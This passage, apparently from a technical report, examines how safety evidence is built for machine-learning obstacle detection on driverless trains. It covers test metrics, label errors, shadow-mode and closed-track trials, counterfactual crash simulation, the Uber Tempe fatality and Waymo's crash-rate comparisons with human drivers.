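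A rough calculation shows how serious that problem is. On straight, level track, the track beyond a given distance covers an image area inversely proportional to the square of that distance. If the camera sees the track from 10 metres ahead onwards, the part beyond 100 metres makes up only (10/100)², or 1%, of all track pixels. A network that marks the first 100 metres perfectly and finds nothing beyond them would therefore score 0.99, higher than the score of about 0.95 for a network that finds the whole track but draws it 5% too wide.

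The average score therefore penalises a nearly harmless error more than one that could prevent the train from braking in time. A train travelling at 100 km/h and braking at 0.7 metres per second squared needs about 550 metres to stop. The experts could avoid this scoring problem by setting a separate threshold for each range of distances, but they would first have to recognise it without help from any standard.

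Weighting by likelihood can similarly hide a high miss rate in uncommon conditions. Suppose fog accounts for 2% of a train's running, and the complete system misses 20% of people in fog. Those misses add only 0.4 percentage points to the overall miss probability, well within the project's 1% objective.

Good average performance can also hide a class of situations that the system always handles badly. Suppose a detector gets ten images of each person as the train approaches, and needs to recognise the person in only one of them. If it misses 10% of images at random, it will miss all ten about once in ten billion encounters. If it instead recognises everyone except people pushing bicycles, and they make up 10% of the people on the track, it is still right on 90% of images, but it misses one person in ten however many images it takes.

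Engineers can look for such groups by comparing their scores. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe.trAIn* describes a metric called Semantic Performance Discrepancy and a visual analysis tool called ScrutinAI, both contributed by a sister institute for doing this. The comparison still depends on somebody thinking of the relevant attribute. If the labels include only "person", engineers cannot calculate a separate score for people with bicycles.

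### Labels and other data problems

Labels also affect every score, because engineers treat them as the correct answer. Schnitzer and colleagues give the example of one annotator marking only the metal rails while another marks the entire track structure. A network will probably learn a systematic mistake in its training labels, although it can often tolerate random ones.

Their countermeasures include written guidelines, a knowledge test for annotators, and manual review of more than *x*% of the labels. They also propose training one copy of the network on accurate labels and another on deliberately damaged ones, then comparing the two on a separate, accurately labelled test set. If the difference is small, label errors of that kind matter little. This result applies to the actual detector only if the detector has the same architecture and training set-up as the two copies. They again leave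 it to experts to set *x* and decide what counts as a small difference.

Siemens Mobility and the Düsseldorf University of Applied Sciences developed two tools that search a dataset for suspicious examples. ECS compares examples in pairs. If two inputs are very similar but their labels are far apart, one label may be wrong, or the network may have to learn a sharp boundary between them. QI² shows how complicated the relationship between inputs and labels is in different parts of the dataset. Meller and colleagues report that QI² worked on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. These images are small and simple, so the result is weak evidence that QI² would work on railway scenes with trees, masts and parked wagons.

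More data would help with several concerns. The partners trained their networks on OSDaR23, a public railway dataset, and on recordings from earlier Siemens Mobility projects. Missing test data delayed the start of the assessors' work, and the project had to extend its schedule by three months. Meller and colleagues mention TAURO, an earlier European project that designed the Data Factory, a shared platform for training data. A shared benchmark such as RAIL-BENCH, by Bätz and colleagues, makes results from different teams easier to compare. But if a benchmark lacks a certain kind of scene, every team that relies on it has the same blind spot.

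### Renewing the evidence after a change

All this evidence applies to one version of the model. Software companies use MLOps, short for machine learning operations, to link development and operation closely so they can release new versions quickly. Zeller and colleagues designed a "safe MLOps" process that connects train engineering, the life cycle of the data and model, and work on the safety case.

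Suppose that engineers retrain the person detector with more images taken at dusk. The process would then run roughly as follows:

1. The engineers check the new images and labels, and store them with a record of their origin.
2. They train the network and test it on its own against its requirements.
3. The software combines the new network with the rest of the system and runs the virtual test field again.
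4. It compares the new scores with the thresholds and replaces the old evidence in the safety case.
5. If a score is too low, the engineers return to the data, the training or the design of the model.
6. If every score is high enough, tests on the target hardware and on real track follow, and an independent assessor examines the revised safety case.

The partners built a prototype of part of this, in which a change to a model automatically started the tests and updated the affected parts of the safety case. Meller and colleagues report that the associated analyses and results stayed consistent after a change. They demonstrated automatic validation reports for two components, the track detector and one stage of the sensor fusion.

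The automation is useful mainly because it prevents oversights. Without it, a safety case could easily cite a robustness test of a version that the engineers replaced months earlier. But people still have to produce or interpret much of the evidence. Zeller and Schnitzer point out that experts have to interpret the three-dimensional histograms that QI² produces, and that software cannot carry out a design review. In 2023, Zeller and colleagues also listed open questions about how to adapt a safety case automatically when the ODD changes, and how an assessor could reuse earlier results for a changed system. The second question is critical for speed, because if retraining takes a week and assessment takes a year, a pipeline that shortens only the retraining saves little time.

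Fast, cheap tests make it easier for developers to pass by luck after repeated attempts, or to gradually tune the model to the test recordings. The assessor therefore needs a test set that the developers never see and a record of every attempt.

The pipeline can also contain errors. Suppose a script silently skips damaged image files, most of which come from rainy days. Every report would then show a recall that is too high, and rerunning the pipeline would reproduce the error. Both Röhrig and TÜV NORD's *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn* criticise the project for not examining whether its tools were fit for purpose. TÜV NORD considers such an examination more important for machine learning than for ordinary programming, because the training tools produce the system's behaviour and their errors are harder to discover in the finished product.

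In *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug (safe.trAln)*, Engel and Ortmeier (2025) present SafAIre, an evaluation platform that tests uploaded models on standardised data and digitally signs the resulting reports. They tried it with real datasets and models such as YOLO v7, a widely used object detector. A signature can reveal that somebody later altered a report, but it doesn't show whether the test images were representative.

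### Four concerns without enough evidence

Zeller and Schnitzer state openly that the project could not show mitigation for four concerns. The reasons differ:

| Concern | Why the project did not show mitigation |
|---|---|
| Gap between synthetic and real data | The authors knew of no published work that demonstrates its absence sufficiently; the project had only a theoretical argument |
| Corner cases | The project lacked methods to identify the corner cases of an ODD and a reliable way to detect unfamiliar scenes |
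| Uncertainty | The project did not address it |
| Data drift | Methods exist, but the project had not applied them to the train |

The gap between synthetic and real data is the hardest of the four to close. Schnitzer and colleagues propose testing whether the detector scores about equally well on both kinds of image and whether its internal neurons respond to both in similar patterns. They want the second test because equal scores depend heavily on which datasets are compared. A detector could score 90% on both while failing on different things, such as distant people in the real images and people in shadow in the synthetic ones.

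For a fair comparison, the real and synthetic datasets also need the same mixture of weather, obstacles and other conditions. Engineers can match these for ordinary scenes, but they generate synthetic images mainly for scenes they cannot record, such as a child running in front of a train. For those scenes, they have no real images for comparison and have to assume that a simulator that is realistic for ordinary scenes is equally realistic for dangerous ones.

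This gap also weakens the evidence for robustness. The test sets for dim light and bad weather consist of artificially altered images, and Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge that engineers must justify treating them as realistic. If darkening a daytime image does not reproduce the glare of a station lamp on wet rails, a good score on darkened images provides little evidence of how the system performs on real nights. Lack of robustness is one of the 17 concerns with a suitable method, but that method depends on resolving one of the four concerns that remain open.

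Even the real recordings have a gap, because the "people" in them were dummies. Dummies don't shift their weight or turn their heads, and their clothes may not vary as real people's do. A detector might also learn to recognise some feature of the dummies that real people lack.

For corner cases, Fraunhofer IKS developed PROWL, a method for detecting objects outside the ODD without training on labelled examples of them. Meller and colleagues explain that this is difficult on a railway because the monitor has to distinguish unfamiliar objects that matter from unfamiliar background, and because the frequency of objects varies greatly. Warnings about harmless background, such as an unusual shed beside the line, would repeatedly stop the train.

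Zeller and Schnitzer write that the project did not address uncertainty, whereas Meller and colleagues describe handling it as a core principle of their architecture. These accounts can both be right. The fusion component estimates the uncertainty in an object's position and existence, and updates the estimate as new measurements arrive. But to resolve the concern about uncertainty, the partners would also have had to show that these estimates are trustworthy. For example, when the system gives a 99% probability that the track is clear, it should be wrong only about once in a hundred times.

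Data drift means that the images a system receives in service gradually become unlike those it learned from, as vegetation grows, camera lenses age, and operators repaint their trains. A monitor should detect such changes and any resulting loss of performance. The project had no train in service, so it could not observe natural drift, but the partners could have imitated it by training the system on summer recordings and checking how the monitor reacted to winter ones. This is probably the easiest of the four gaps to narrow.

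### Will the obstacles stay the same?

Concept drift is a change in the correct answer for a given image. Zeller and Schnitzer consider it irrelevant because the obstacles will not change significantly over time. Their example is that humans will not evolve during the lifetime of a regional train.

This assumption is sensible for the person detector. Clothes will change and new kinds of scooter will appear, but a person on a scooter is still a person, so these changes count as data drift. They are still a problem, because data drift is one of the four concerns without enough evidence.

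The assumption is weaker for the train's decision to brake. Under the project's requirements, the operator decides which objects call for a reaction. Suppose an operator tells the system to ignore branches below a certain size, then changes the rule after a derailment. The correct answer for the same image may now be different, so labels and test results based on the old rule are out of date. Regional trains often run for 30 years or more, so at least one such change is likely.

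The engineers could keep such rules outside the networks. The detector would report a branch and its size, and conventional software would decide whether to brake. Adding a rule would then mean changing a list instead of retraining, though the detector would still need to recognise every object that might appear on the list. The safety case should at least state that a change to the operator's lists is a reason to reassess concept drift.

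### The assessors' verdict

Röhrig reported poor test performance, and TÜV NORD also found that the detector did not reach the required 600-metre range. Neither Röhrig nor Meller and colleagues state what share of obstacles it detected, so it is impossible to tell how far it was from the 1% objective.

Meller and colleagues sound more positive, writing that the technical concepts were successfully validated in realistic scenarios and that the TÜV companies found the approach plausible and comprehensible, with reservations because the system was a prototype. The assessors also found the procedure promising, but concluded that the partners had not fully proved that their countermeasures work. A method can be sound even if the first detector developed with it is poor, but until a good detector has gone through the whole procedure, nobody knows whether the procedure separates good detectors from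 bad ones.

Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a network's answer. Meller and colleagues regard them as decisive for the safety argument because they can show whether a network reaches the right answer for the right reason. If the highlighted area covers the person, the network has probably responded to the person and not, say, to the platform edge where people usually stand. Röhrig was particularly critical of these maps, objecting that their interpretation is highly subjective. The partners reduced this problem by measuring the overlap between the highlighted area and the labelled object, but someone still has to decide how much overlap is enough.

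Röhrig also found the argument for different, mutually supporting detection paths incomplete. Meller and colleagues present the combination of learned and conventional detectors as a main feature of the safety architecture, but according to Röhrig, the project considered this idea and did not implement it concretely. Any claim that one path makes up for another's weaknesses therefore still needs evidence.

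The assessment led to an unusual addition to the standard railway safety report. "Section 2½" covers the uncertainties typical of learned systems, especially dangerous faults that tests have revealed but engineers could not correct. A programmer can usually find and change the faulty line in conventional software, but the only remedy for a neural network may be retraining, which can cause new errors elsewhere. In the new section, the supplier must disclose such faults and argue that the residual risk is acceptable.

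### When the list is incomplete

Even a detector that met every requirement for all 22 concerns could have a dangerous weakness that nobody had listed. Zeller and Schnitzer raise the same objection to other methods. They note that the safety case for SMIRK, the simulated braking system, became huge despite its restricted ODD, and that it is still unclear whether the case is complete.

In defence of their own method, Schnitzer and colleagues say that such lists are not meant to be complete. They argue that a list compiled from the literature reflects the state of the art and is comparable with established ways of identifying hazards, and that engineers should extend it when a use case reveals new concerns. They add that the method does not estimate a system's probability of causing harm. They see it as one part of a wider safety case, where it strengthens confidence that the developers have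 managed AI-specific problems.

Using an incomplete list of AI concerns is defensible, because conventional hazard lists are incomplete too and have still helped make railways very safe. But conventional lists draw on many decades of accidents, whereas the list of AI concerns comes mostly from research papers. No driverless train with learned obstacle detection has yet run on an open main line long enough to reveal what the researchers overlooked.

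The list also shows where evidence is missing. An assessor can see at once that the project has not resolved data drift, which might be hard to notice in a long argument organised differently.

Even a complete list would not be enough, because concerns and conditions interact. Under the robustness requirement, engineers test each of the six groups of conditions separately. A detector may work at dusk, in rain or with a dirty lens, yet fail when all three occur together. Six groups form 15 pairs and 20 sets of three, and each group covers many conditions. Meeting every requirement separately also doesn't give engineers an overall miss probability. To estimate that, they still need the statistical trials described earlier, run under a realistic mixture of conditions.

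Engineers could test the list by trying to assign every failure found in a trial to one of the concerns. If 100 representative failures all fit, the engineers could be 95% confident, by the zero-failure formula, that no more than about 3% of failures are of an unlisted kind. But "unreliability in corner cases" is broad enough to fit almost any failure. To make the test meaningful, the engineers would have to write down before the trial which scenes they expect to cause trouble, and count every other failure as a gap in the list.

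## Trials in which the model cannot act alone

To find failures that nobody predicted, engineers have to put a system into real surroundings before they know how dangerous it is. They can limit the harm by running it in shadow mode, on a closed track or with a safety operator on board.

AutomatedTrain, the German project on driverless shunting and stabling, ran from July 2023 to September 2026 and used elements of all three. The federal economics ministry provided about 42.6 million euros, and the nine partners fitted two trains with nearly identical sensors but different detection software. A Stuttgart S-Bahn train ran Bosch Engineering's software passively on public track, and a Siemens Mireo drove itself on closed sites. Machine learning plays no part in its safety functions, so the project is mainly useful as an example of how to run such trials.

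### A passive detector on public track

*Umrüstung eines S-Bahn Elektrotriebzuges der BR 430 für das Förderprojekt AutomatedTrain* (Weinbeer, Lehnert and Hoffmann, 2026) describes how the team prepared the Stuttgart train. From October 2025, a driver took it at up to 20 km/h through test scenarios with obstacles on the track in Hennigsdorf, near Berlin. In February 2026 it went to the Stuttgart area to record data on the public line between Esslingen and Kirchheim. Its sensors produce about 1.5 gigabytes per second, so the 120-terabyte recorder that Digitale Schiene Deutschland describes would fill in about 22 hours.

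The new equipment has no access to the train's controls, and a qualified driver drives every run in the usual way. A test module works out how a driverless train should react to each detected object, for example by sounding the horn or making an emergency stop, so engineers can examine the decision as well as the detection. According to Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Equipping an Electric Multiple Unit with a Sensor-Based Obstacle Detection System* (2026), the train is not authorised for driverless operation on the national network.

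The safety assessment covered 50 points about the conversion. Many of the changes affected safety, but none counted as significant under the common safety method, and the train kept its existing authorisation. Much of the appeal of shadow mode is that nobody has to show that the detector works. The operator only has to show that the new equipment leaves the train as safe as before, for instance that sharing a wheel sensor's signal does not disturb the train protection system.

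A trial on the Berlin S-Bahn had similar aims. Siemens announced in *Innovative obstacle detection system is being tested for the first time* that it would put lidars and an infrared camera on up to ten trains and record in the background for a year. It wanted to measure performance in rain, fog, snow and dirt, and to find settings that avoid false alarms. Siemens expected the system to be ready afterwards as an emergency braking assistant for drivers. The partners do not appear to have published any results, but AutomatedTrain's engineers drew on the trial when they designed their sensors.

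GTSI-HITACHI's *Obstacle Detection System Dataset* (2025) comes from Tram 1013, which collected radar, lidar and camera data while in service in Florence. It contains measurements of objects that the system detected in one section of the line at different times. Researchers could use them to study how steadily the system tracks an object. But a pedestrian whom the system never detected would have no entry, so researchers cannot calculate a miss rate from the detections alone. Railway Gazette reports that another tram in regular service, in Oslo, is gathering data to train future models to tell dangerous situations from harmless ones.

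Trials in real surroundings can expose problems even when a human controls the vehicle. *The Autonomous Siemens Tram* (2021) reports that in an earlier tram trial with sensors made for cars, most radar and lidar detections were of the tramway's own infrastructure. Cameras mounted high on the windscreen sometimes missed objects close to the tram. AutomatedTrain's engineers compare every detection with a digital map to discard fixed infrastructure, and they use ultrasonic sensors to cover the space directly in front of the train.

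The map can also cause errors. If a maintenance crew installs a new cabinet beside the rails and nobody updates the map, the train may brake for it. If a person stands right beside a mapped mast, the software may discard the person along with the mast. Passive runs are good at finding the first kind of error but not the second, because only the first produces an alarm.

### Turning disagreements into evidence

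A shadow-mode trial produces far more data than anyone can watch. Engineers can start by comparing what the system would have done with what the driver did:

| System's intended reaction | Driver's reaction | What reviewers need to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Brake or sound the horn | Brakes or sounds the horn | Whether both reacted to the same object, and which reacted first |
| Brake or sound the horn | None | Whether it was a false alarm, a harmless object, or a danger the driver overlooked |
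| None | Brakes or sounds the horn | Whether the system missed an obstacle, or the driver was reacting to something else, such as a signal |
| None | None | Whether anything was there at all |

Reviewers use the driver's reaction only to decide where to look. The human baselines showed that drivers notice people late in the dark, so treating the driver as always right would count some of the system's best detections as false alarms.

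Reviewers can often identify an object from images the train recorded later. A grey smudge 400 metres ahead may be impossible to identify in a single image, but images taken 20 seconds later, when the train is closer, can show that it was a person in a raincoat. The reviewers can then label the person in every earlier image and work out the distance at which the system should have reacted and the distance at which it did.

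Engineers can turn each confirmed miss into a permanent test that every later version has to pass, and they can add similar images to the training data. If the model missed a person in a raincoat, for example, they can train it on recordings of other people in raincoats and use the original recording only for testing.

Weinbeer and colleagues explain that the team mounted the sensors on the two AutomatedTrain vehicles in positions as similar as possible so that each train's software could process the other train's raw data. This checks whether the software has merely memorised recordings from its own train. The trains have different shapes, so engineers first have to convert the measurements to a common frame of reference.

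Running two detectors on the same recordings can also help with the last row of the table. Suppose reviewers confirm 80 real objects found by the first detector and 70 found by the second, with 60 found by both. The first detector therefore found 60 of the second's 70 objects, or about 86%. If it found the same share of all objects, there were 80 / 0.86, or about 93, in total. Together the detectors found 90 different objects, so there were probably about three that neither found.

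Biologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from repeated catches. The calculation works only if the detectors miss objects independently. If there were also 20 people lying flat whom neither detector could recognise, the counts would not change and the estimate would still be three. Shared weaknesses make the estimate too low, and two camera-based detectors probably share many.

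Reviewers can avoid this assumption by checking randomly chosen stretches where neither the system nor the driver reacted, but this is a slow way to find rare events. If they find no missed obstacles in 300 randomly chosen minutes, the zero-failure formula gives an upper limit of about 1% on the share of such minutes that contain one. The system could still miss an obstacle about every 100 minutes.

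### What passive running leaves out

If dangerous obstacles are as rare as safe.trAIn estimates, ten Berlin trains would meet fewer than ten in a year, far short of the 299 needed for the 1% objective. Even detecting all ten out of ten would be consistent with a miss probability of up to 26%.

False alarms can occur during any hour on the line. To show with 95% confidence that the rate of needless emergency stops is at most one per 1,000 hours, engineers need about 3,000 hours without one. A single train takes little more than a year to run that long, and ten trains take about six weeks. The Berlin trial could therefore realistically aim to avoid false alarms, but not to measure how often the system misses people.

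Engineers have to fill the gap with staged or artificial scenes. In *D7.6*, Neumaier, Köppel and colleagues (2026) describe an open dataset from the European project R2DATO that combines real recordings from German and French railways with simulated obstacles. They call it a prototype-scale release, with few annotated scenes and mostly static simulations. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026) draws a similar contrast between two public datasets, one recorded during a train's normal operation and the other, RailGoerl24, made up of staged scenes.

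The recordings also show only what happened after the driver's own decisions. A driver might see someone near the track early and slow from 40 to 20 km/h before the passive system detects the person at 60 metres. At a braking rate of 0.7 metres per second squared, a train needs about 22 metres to stop from 20 km/h, so the detection appears to leave ample room. If the driver had not slowed down, the train would have needed about 88 metres to stop from 40 km/h, more than the distance available. Reviewers therefore have to judge each detection against the speed the system itself would have chosen, which requires a simulation.

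Shadow trials also don't show how much disruption false alarms would cause. A shadow system might report a phantom obstacle for a tenth of a second without affecting the journey, but a driverless train acting on the same alarm might make an emergency stop and then wait for the control centre to release it. The number of alarms in the log may also differ from the number of stops the train would have made. Five alarms within a minute might have led to only one stop, after which the train would have approached the next bridge later and in different light.

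### Driverless on a closed track

The Mireo could carry out its decisions at Siemens' test centre in Wegberg-Wildenrath, where it travelled from a siding to a platform and back at up to 40 km/h and braked for obstacles by itself. The partners presented the project on 8 September 2026 at a railway site in Berlin-Spandau, according to Railvolution's *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel* (2026).

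The system performed the functions of GoA4, but the runs were not fully driverless. The boundary conditions published by Digitale Schiene Deutschland include a protected environment and a safety driver on the train.

The use case had several other exclusions:

- Besides passengers and level crossings, the partners left out sections without overhead power.
- The designers assumed that the European Train Control System would keep trains apart, so the obstacle detector did not have to prevent collisions between trains.
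- A train that had stopped for an obstacle could not restart by itself; the control centre had to decide.

The speed limit makes the task much easier. A train braking at 0.7 metres per second squared needs about six times the distance to stop from 100 km/h as from 40 km/h, so its detector needs a correspondingly longer range.

The designers divided the surroundings into four zones, each with a fixed reaction:

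| Zone | What triggers a reaction | Reaction, besides a report to the control centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person or object on the train's path, within emergency braking distance | Horn and emergency brake |
| 2 | A person beside the path and moving towards it | Horn and normal brake |
| 3 | A person or object on the path, further away | Horn and normal brake |
| 4 | An unauthorised person beside the path or further off | None |

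Only the reaction in zone 1 has a safety integrity level, SIL 1, which is one level below the target in safe.trAIn. The emergency brake command bypasses the train protection computer and goes straight to the vehicle's controls, which shortens the reaction time. A closed track is the first place where engineers can test this whole chain on a moving train, including the delay between the command and when the brakes grip.

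The zones also depend on how people behave. Zone 2 is wide enough for a person who hears the horn to stop before reaching the track. Zone 3 is long enough for a person on the track to leave it before the train gets within emergency braking distance. Engineers can't check these distances with dummies alone, because a dummy can't hear a horn. They need data on how quickly real people react, including people wearing headphones. Passive runs in Stuttgart could supply some of it whenever a driver sounds the horn.

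Siemens' *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel* describes a safety platform, AVVO, that brings the train to a safe state after any malfunction. This covers functional safety, but not cases where a detector is working but still fails to recognise a person.

TÜV Süd, the independent assessor, examined the architecture and the requirements. This work belongs to phases 1 to 5 of the EN 50126 life cycle, which run from the concept through risk analysis to dividing the requirements among the subsystems. Design, integration and validation come later, so the assessment is evidence that the partners specified a suitable system, but not that either train meets the specification.

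The partners' public accounts of the two trains give no detection rate, miss rate or rate of needless braking, and omit the number of runs and staged obstacles. An outsider can conclude that the Mireo can stop for an obstacle, but cannot estimate how often it would fail to.

Trains may not restart automatically after an emergency stop. The obstacle may be lying under the coupler, where the sensors cannot see it, or the train may have run over something without anyone noticing. *Driving-Over Detection in the Railway Environment* (Herrmann, Chenkov and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of whether sensors could detect that a train had run over something. A locomotive pushed off a freight wagon fitted with 42 sensors. The wagon then rolled over steel, wood, roof tiles and animal bones, 60 objects in all, at 5, 10 and 15 km/h.

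A neural network that analysed vibrations distinguished these events from normal running, including the jolts from switches, with a mean accuracy of 99.6%. Two simpler methods based on thresholds reached 85.3% and 88.6%. The 99.6% is probably too high for real service, because the wagon made two runs over each object at each speed and the team divided the data between training and testing at random. The network may have trained on one run over a roof tile and been tested on the other run at the same speed. A fairer test would keep every run over certain kinds of object out of the training data.

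During the trial, the microphones picked up other trains, and the laser sensors sometimes gave stronger signals when there was no object than when there was one. The team dropped both from the evaluation and relied on the accelerometers.

The Siemens-led project RemODtrAIn succeeds AutomatedTrain and reintroduces learned detection. Its partners are developing remote control for an ICE 4 high-speed train and AI-supported obstacle detection for depots.

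### With a safety driver on the main line

A Dutch trial went further than AutomatedTrain by letting the system drive on a public railway. Europe's Rail's *D38.4* (2026) describes 49 runs between Hengelo and Enschede from June to September 2025, on a line with a speed limit of 125 km/h. The train detected signals and obstacles and controlled its own brakes. A safety driver and test staff were on board for every run, and operators in Utrecht could drive the train remotely if the automation could not continue.

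The runs totalled about 392 kilometres and 9 hours 45 minutes, mostly in daylight and in dry or mildly wet weather. That is enough to show that the parts work together on a real line, but it provides very little evidence about residual risk. Even if nothing had gone wrong, the zero-failure formula would support only a claim of no more than one failure every three and a quarter hours.

A safety driver on a fast train also has to choose between braking immediately and waiting to see whether the system will brake. At 125 km/h the train covers about 35 metres every second, so a driver who sees a person ahead and waits three seconds uses up more than 100 metres of stopping distance. A careful driver won't wait, so nobody learns whether the system would have braked.

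### What would have happened without the takeover

Developers of automated cars try to recover the missing outcome through counterfactual simulation. After a takeover, they proceed roughly as follows:

1. They load the recorded scene up to the moment when the operator intervened.
2. They let the driving software continue in a simulator as if nobody had touched the controls.
3. They replay the movements of other road users, and replace the recording with a model of human behaviour once those people would have had something new to react to.
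4. If the simulated car hits anything, they estimate the speed and the likely injuries, and count the event with the real crashes.

The third step requires the most judgement, because whether a takeover prevented a crash can depend on the reaction time assumed for another driver. For example, an automated car might begin to change lanes in front of a faster one before the operator steers back. In the simulation, the lane change goes ahead with the other car 24 metres behind and closing at 8 metres per second. If its driver brakes at 4 metres per second squared after 1.5 seconds, it stops closing with 4 metres to spare. If the driver takes 2.5 seconds to react, the cars collide at a relative speed of about 20 km/h.

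The best-known use of the method is by Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) covers 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix, Arizona, nearly all of it with a trained operator at the wheel. It reports 47 collisions and minor contacts, of which 18 happened on the road and 29 occurred only in simulations of what would have followed if the operator had not taken over. By this estimate, the operators prevented 62% of the collisions and contacts.

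The cars had about 3 actual crashes per million miles with operators supervising. Without the operators, the estimate is 7.7, or 2.6 times as many. A crash record from supervised driving reflects the car and its operator together, so it can't be used to measure the car's safety without an operator.

Because there were only 47 events, the 62% has a 95% interval of about 47% to 74%, even assuming every simulation was right. Waymo also ran the simulations itself, using its own software and behaviour models it chose. But publishing the simulated crashes made its record look worse, which is some reason to take the exercise seriously. Nearly all the events involved a mistake or traffic violation by another road user, so the results depend heavily on how well the models imitate bad driving.

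Takeovers can also cause crashes. In October 2018, a Waymo operator in Mountain View, California, took control of the vehicle to avoid a car moving into its lane, steered into the next lane, and hit a motorcyclist. Waymo concluded from a simulation that its software would have slowed down and avoided both the car and the motorcyclist. A complete account has to include the crashes that takeovers cause as well as those they prevent.

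### Why disengagement counts mislead

Simulation takes a lot of work, and outsiders cannot repeat it without the company's data. The public has often relied on a simpler number, the miles driven per disengagement. A disengagement occurs when the automated system hands over control or the operator takes it. California's rules for testing automated cars required companies to report disengagements every year, and newspapers used the reports to rank the companies.

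In the reports for 2019, the Chinese company Baidu averaged 18,050 miles per disengagement, compared with 13,219 for Waymo. But Baidu had only six disengagements in 108,300 miles, while Waymo had 110 in about 1.45 million. A company with the same rate as Waymo would have had a 29% chance of six or fewer disengagements over Baidu's distance, so the difference could easily be luck.

The comparison would have been unfair even with more data, because one fleet may drive on wide suburban roads and another in a city centre. The rules also left companies to judge which takeovers were necessary for safety, and companies could apply different standards. Each takeover counts equally, whether the car was stuck behind a delivery van or about to hit a child.

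The number of miles driven per takeover depends on the operator as much as on the software. If two operators each test the same car for 10,000 miles, one might take over whenever the car seems hesitant, 50 times in all, while the other waits until a collision looks likely and takes over five times. The second operator's figure is ten times better, although the software is identical and the second test was more dangerous. A company that wants a good figure has a reason to prefer the second operator.

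Disengagements remain useful inside a company, where engineers can examine each one and fix its cause. Estimating risk requires knowing how many takeovers prevented a crash and how severe those crashes would have been. Zhao and colleagues' warning about falling takeover rates applies here too.

### When the supervisor fails

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road. It was the first time an automated test car had killed a pedestrian. A safety operator was at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in a 2019 report.

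The sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and the classification changed several times. After each change it discarded her previous movements, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It had no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before any hard braking, because false alarms had been causing needless emergency stops. The delay was meant to let the system check the danger or the operator take over. After the delay, the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently, since Uber had not designed it to brake hard when braking could no longer prevent a crash. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. By a rough calculation, braking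 at 7 metres per second squared from the moment of detection would have reduced the impact speed to about 17 miles per hour, which pedestrians usually survive.

The operator looked down at a phone for most of the six seconds before the impact, and looked up about one second before it. Investigators named this distraction as the probable cause. They also blamed Uber for assessing its risks poorly, supervising its operators weakly and failing to guard against complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that nearly always works. Some months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one. It had also switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking during automated driving.

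Uber's one-second delay made safety depend less on the software and more on the operator. It reduced false alarms but led to later braking, much as SMIRK's monitor did. Both were justified on the grounds that a human could still brake. The strength of that justification depends on the evidence that the human will be watching.

That evidence gets weaker as the software improves. If a car makes a dangerous error every 100 miles and its operator catches 99% of them, one error gets through every 10,000 miles. With better software that makes only one error every 10,000 miles, the operator may go for months without having to do anything. If the catch rate then falls to 60%, one error gets through every 25,000 miles, so a 100-fold improvement in the software makes people on the road only 2.5 times as safe.

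After the crash, Uber suspended its road tests. Before resuming them, it removed the one-second delay, kept the Volvo's emergency braking active, installed cameras to check whether operators were watching the road, and put a second person back in the car. The second person should help, but after hours of watching an uneventful road, both people may be looking away when the car makes a mistake.

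## Crash rates of driverless cars in public service

Measuring the crash rate of a car without a safety operator doesn't require estimating what would have happened if the operator had not taken over. Waymo has the largest public record of such driving. According to Waymo's online safety hub, its cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles (with no human driver or safety operator in the car) by the end of June 2026. They now drive about 4 million miles a week.

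The crash record covers the whole service, so a low crash rate may come from the neural networks, the safety methods around them, the maps, cautious routes or the remote staff who respond to the cars' requests for help. Crash counts cannot separate these effects. Waymo treats the hub as a check on its safety case after deployment. Before deployment, Waymo uses internal acceptance criteria to decide whether a software release is safe enough.

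### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

Waymo publishes its mileage by city: 92.1 million miles in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. The crash data come from reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, under a 2021 order. Until June 2025, companies had to report nearly any physical contact. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, neither vehicle's speed changed by 1 mph or more.

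Human drivers rarely call the police about such bumps, so the hub concentrates on three outcomes:

- Someone in the crash reports an injury.
- An airbag opens in any vehicle.
- Police record an incapacitating injury or a death.

Waymo counts a crash regardless of who caused it, and an injury to anyone involved counts, inside or outside its car.

Waymo's researchers calculate the human benchmark by dividing the number of vehicles in police-reported crashes by the miles people drive, using the same counties for both and excluding freeways. They then weight the result by where Waymo's cars drive. Suppose people have eight injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their average is 3.2. If Waymo does 70% of its driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 6.2. A Waymo rate of 1 would be 69% below the human average and 84% below the fair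 benchmark.

Some differences between Waymo's driving and human driving remain in the comparison. Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages.

Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. In 2022 American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, which comes to 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company counts every crash that one of its own cars has, so the second figure is the right comparison. A fleet that crashed as often as the average car would look nearly 80% worse than average if it were compared with the first.

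### From 7 million miles to 271 million

*Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, was the first study in the series. It covered 7.14 million rider-only miles driven up to October 2023 and reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, 85% below the human benchmark of 2.80. The rate for all police-reported crashes was 55% below the human benchmark.

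A rate of 0.41 over that distance amounts to three crashes. A fourth would have lowered the reduction to 80%, the figure *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) cites for the same study. Kusano and colleagues described the results as a directional indicator, to use alongside other methods in a safety case.

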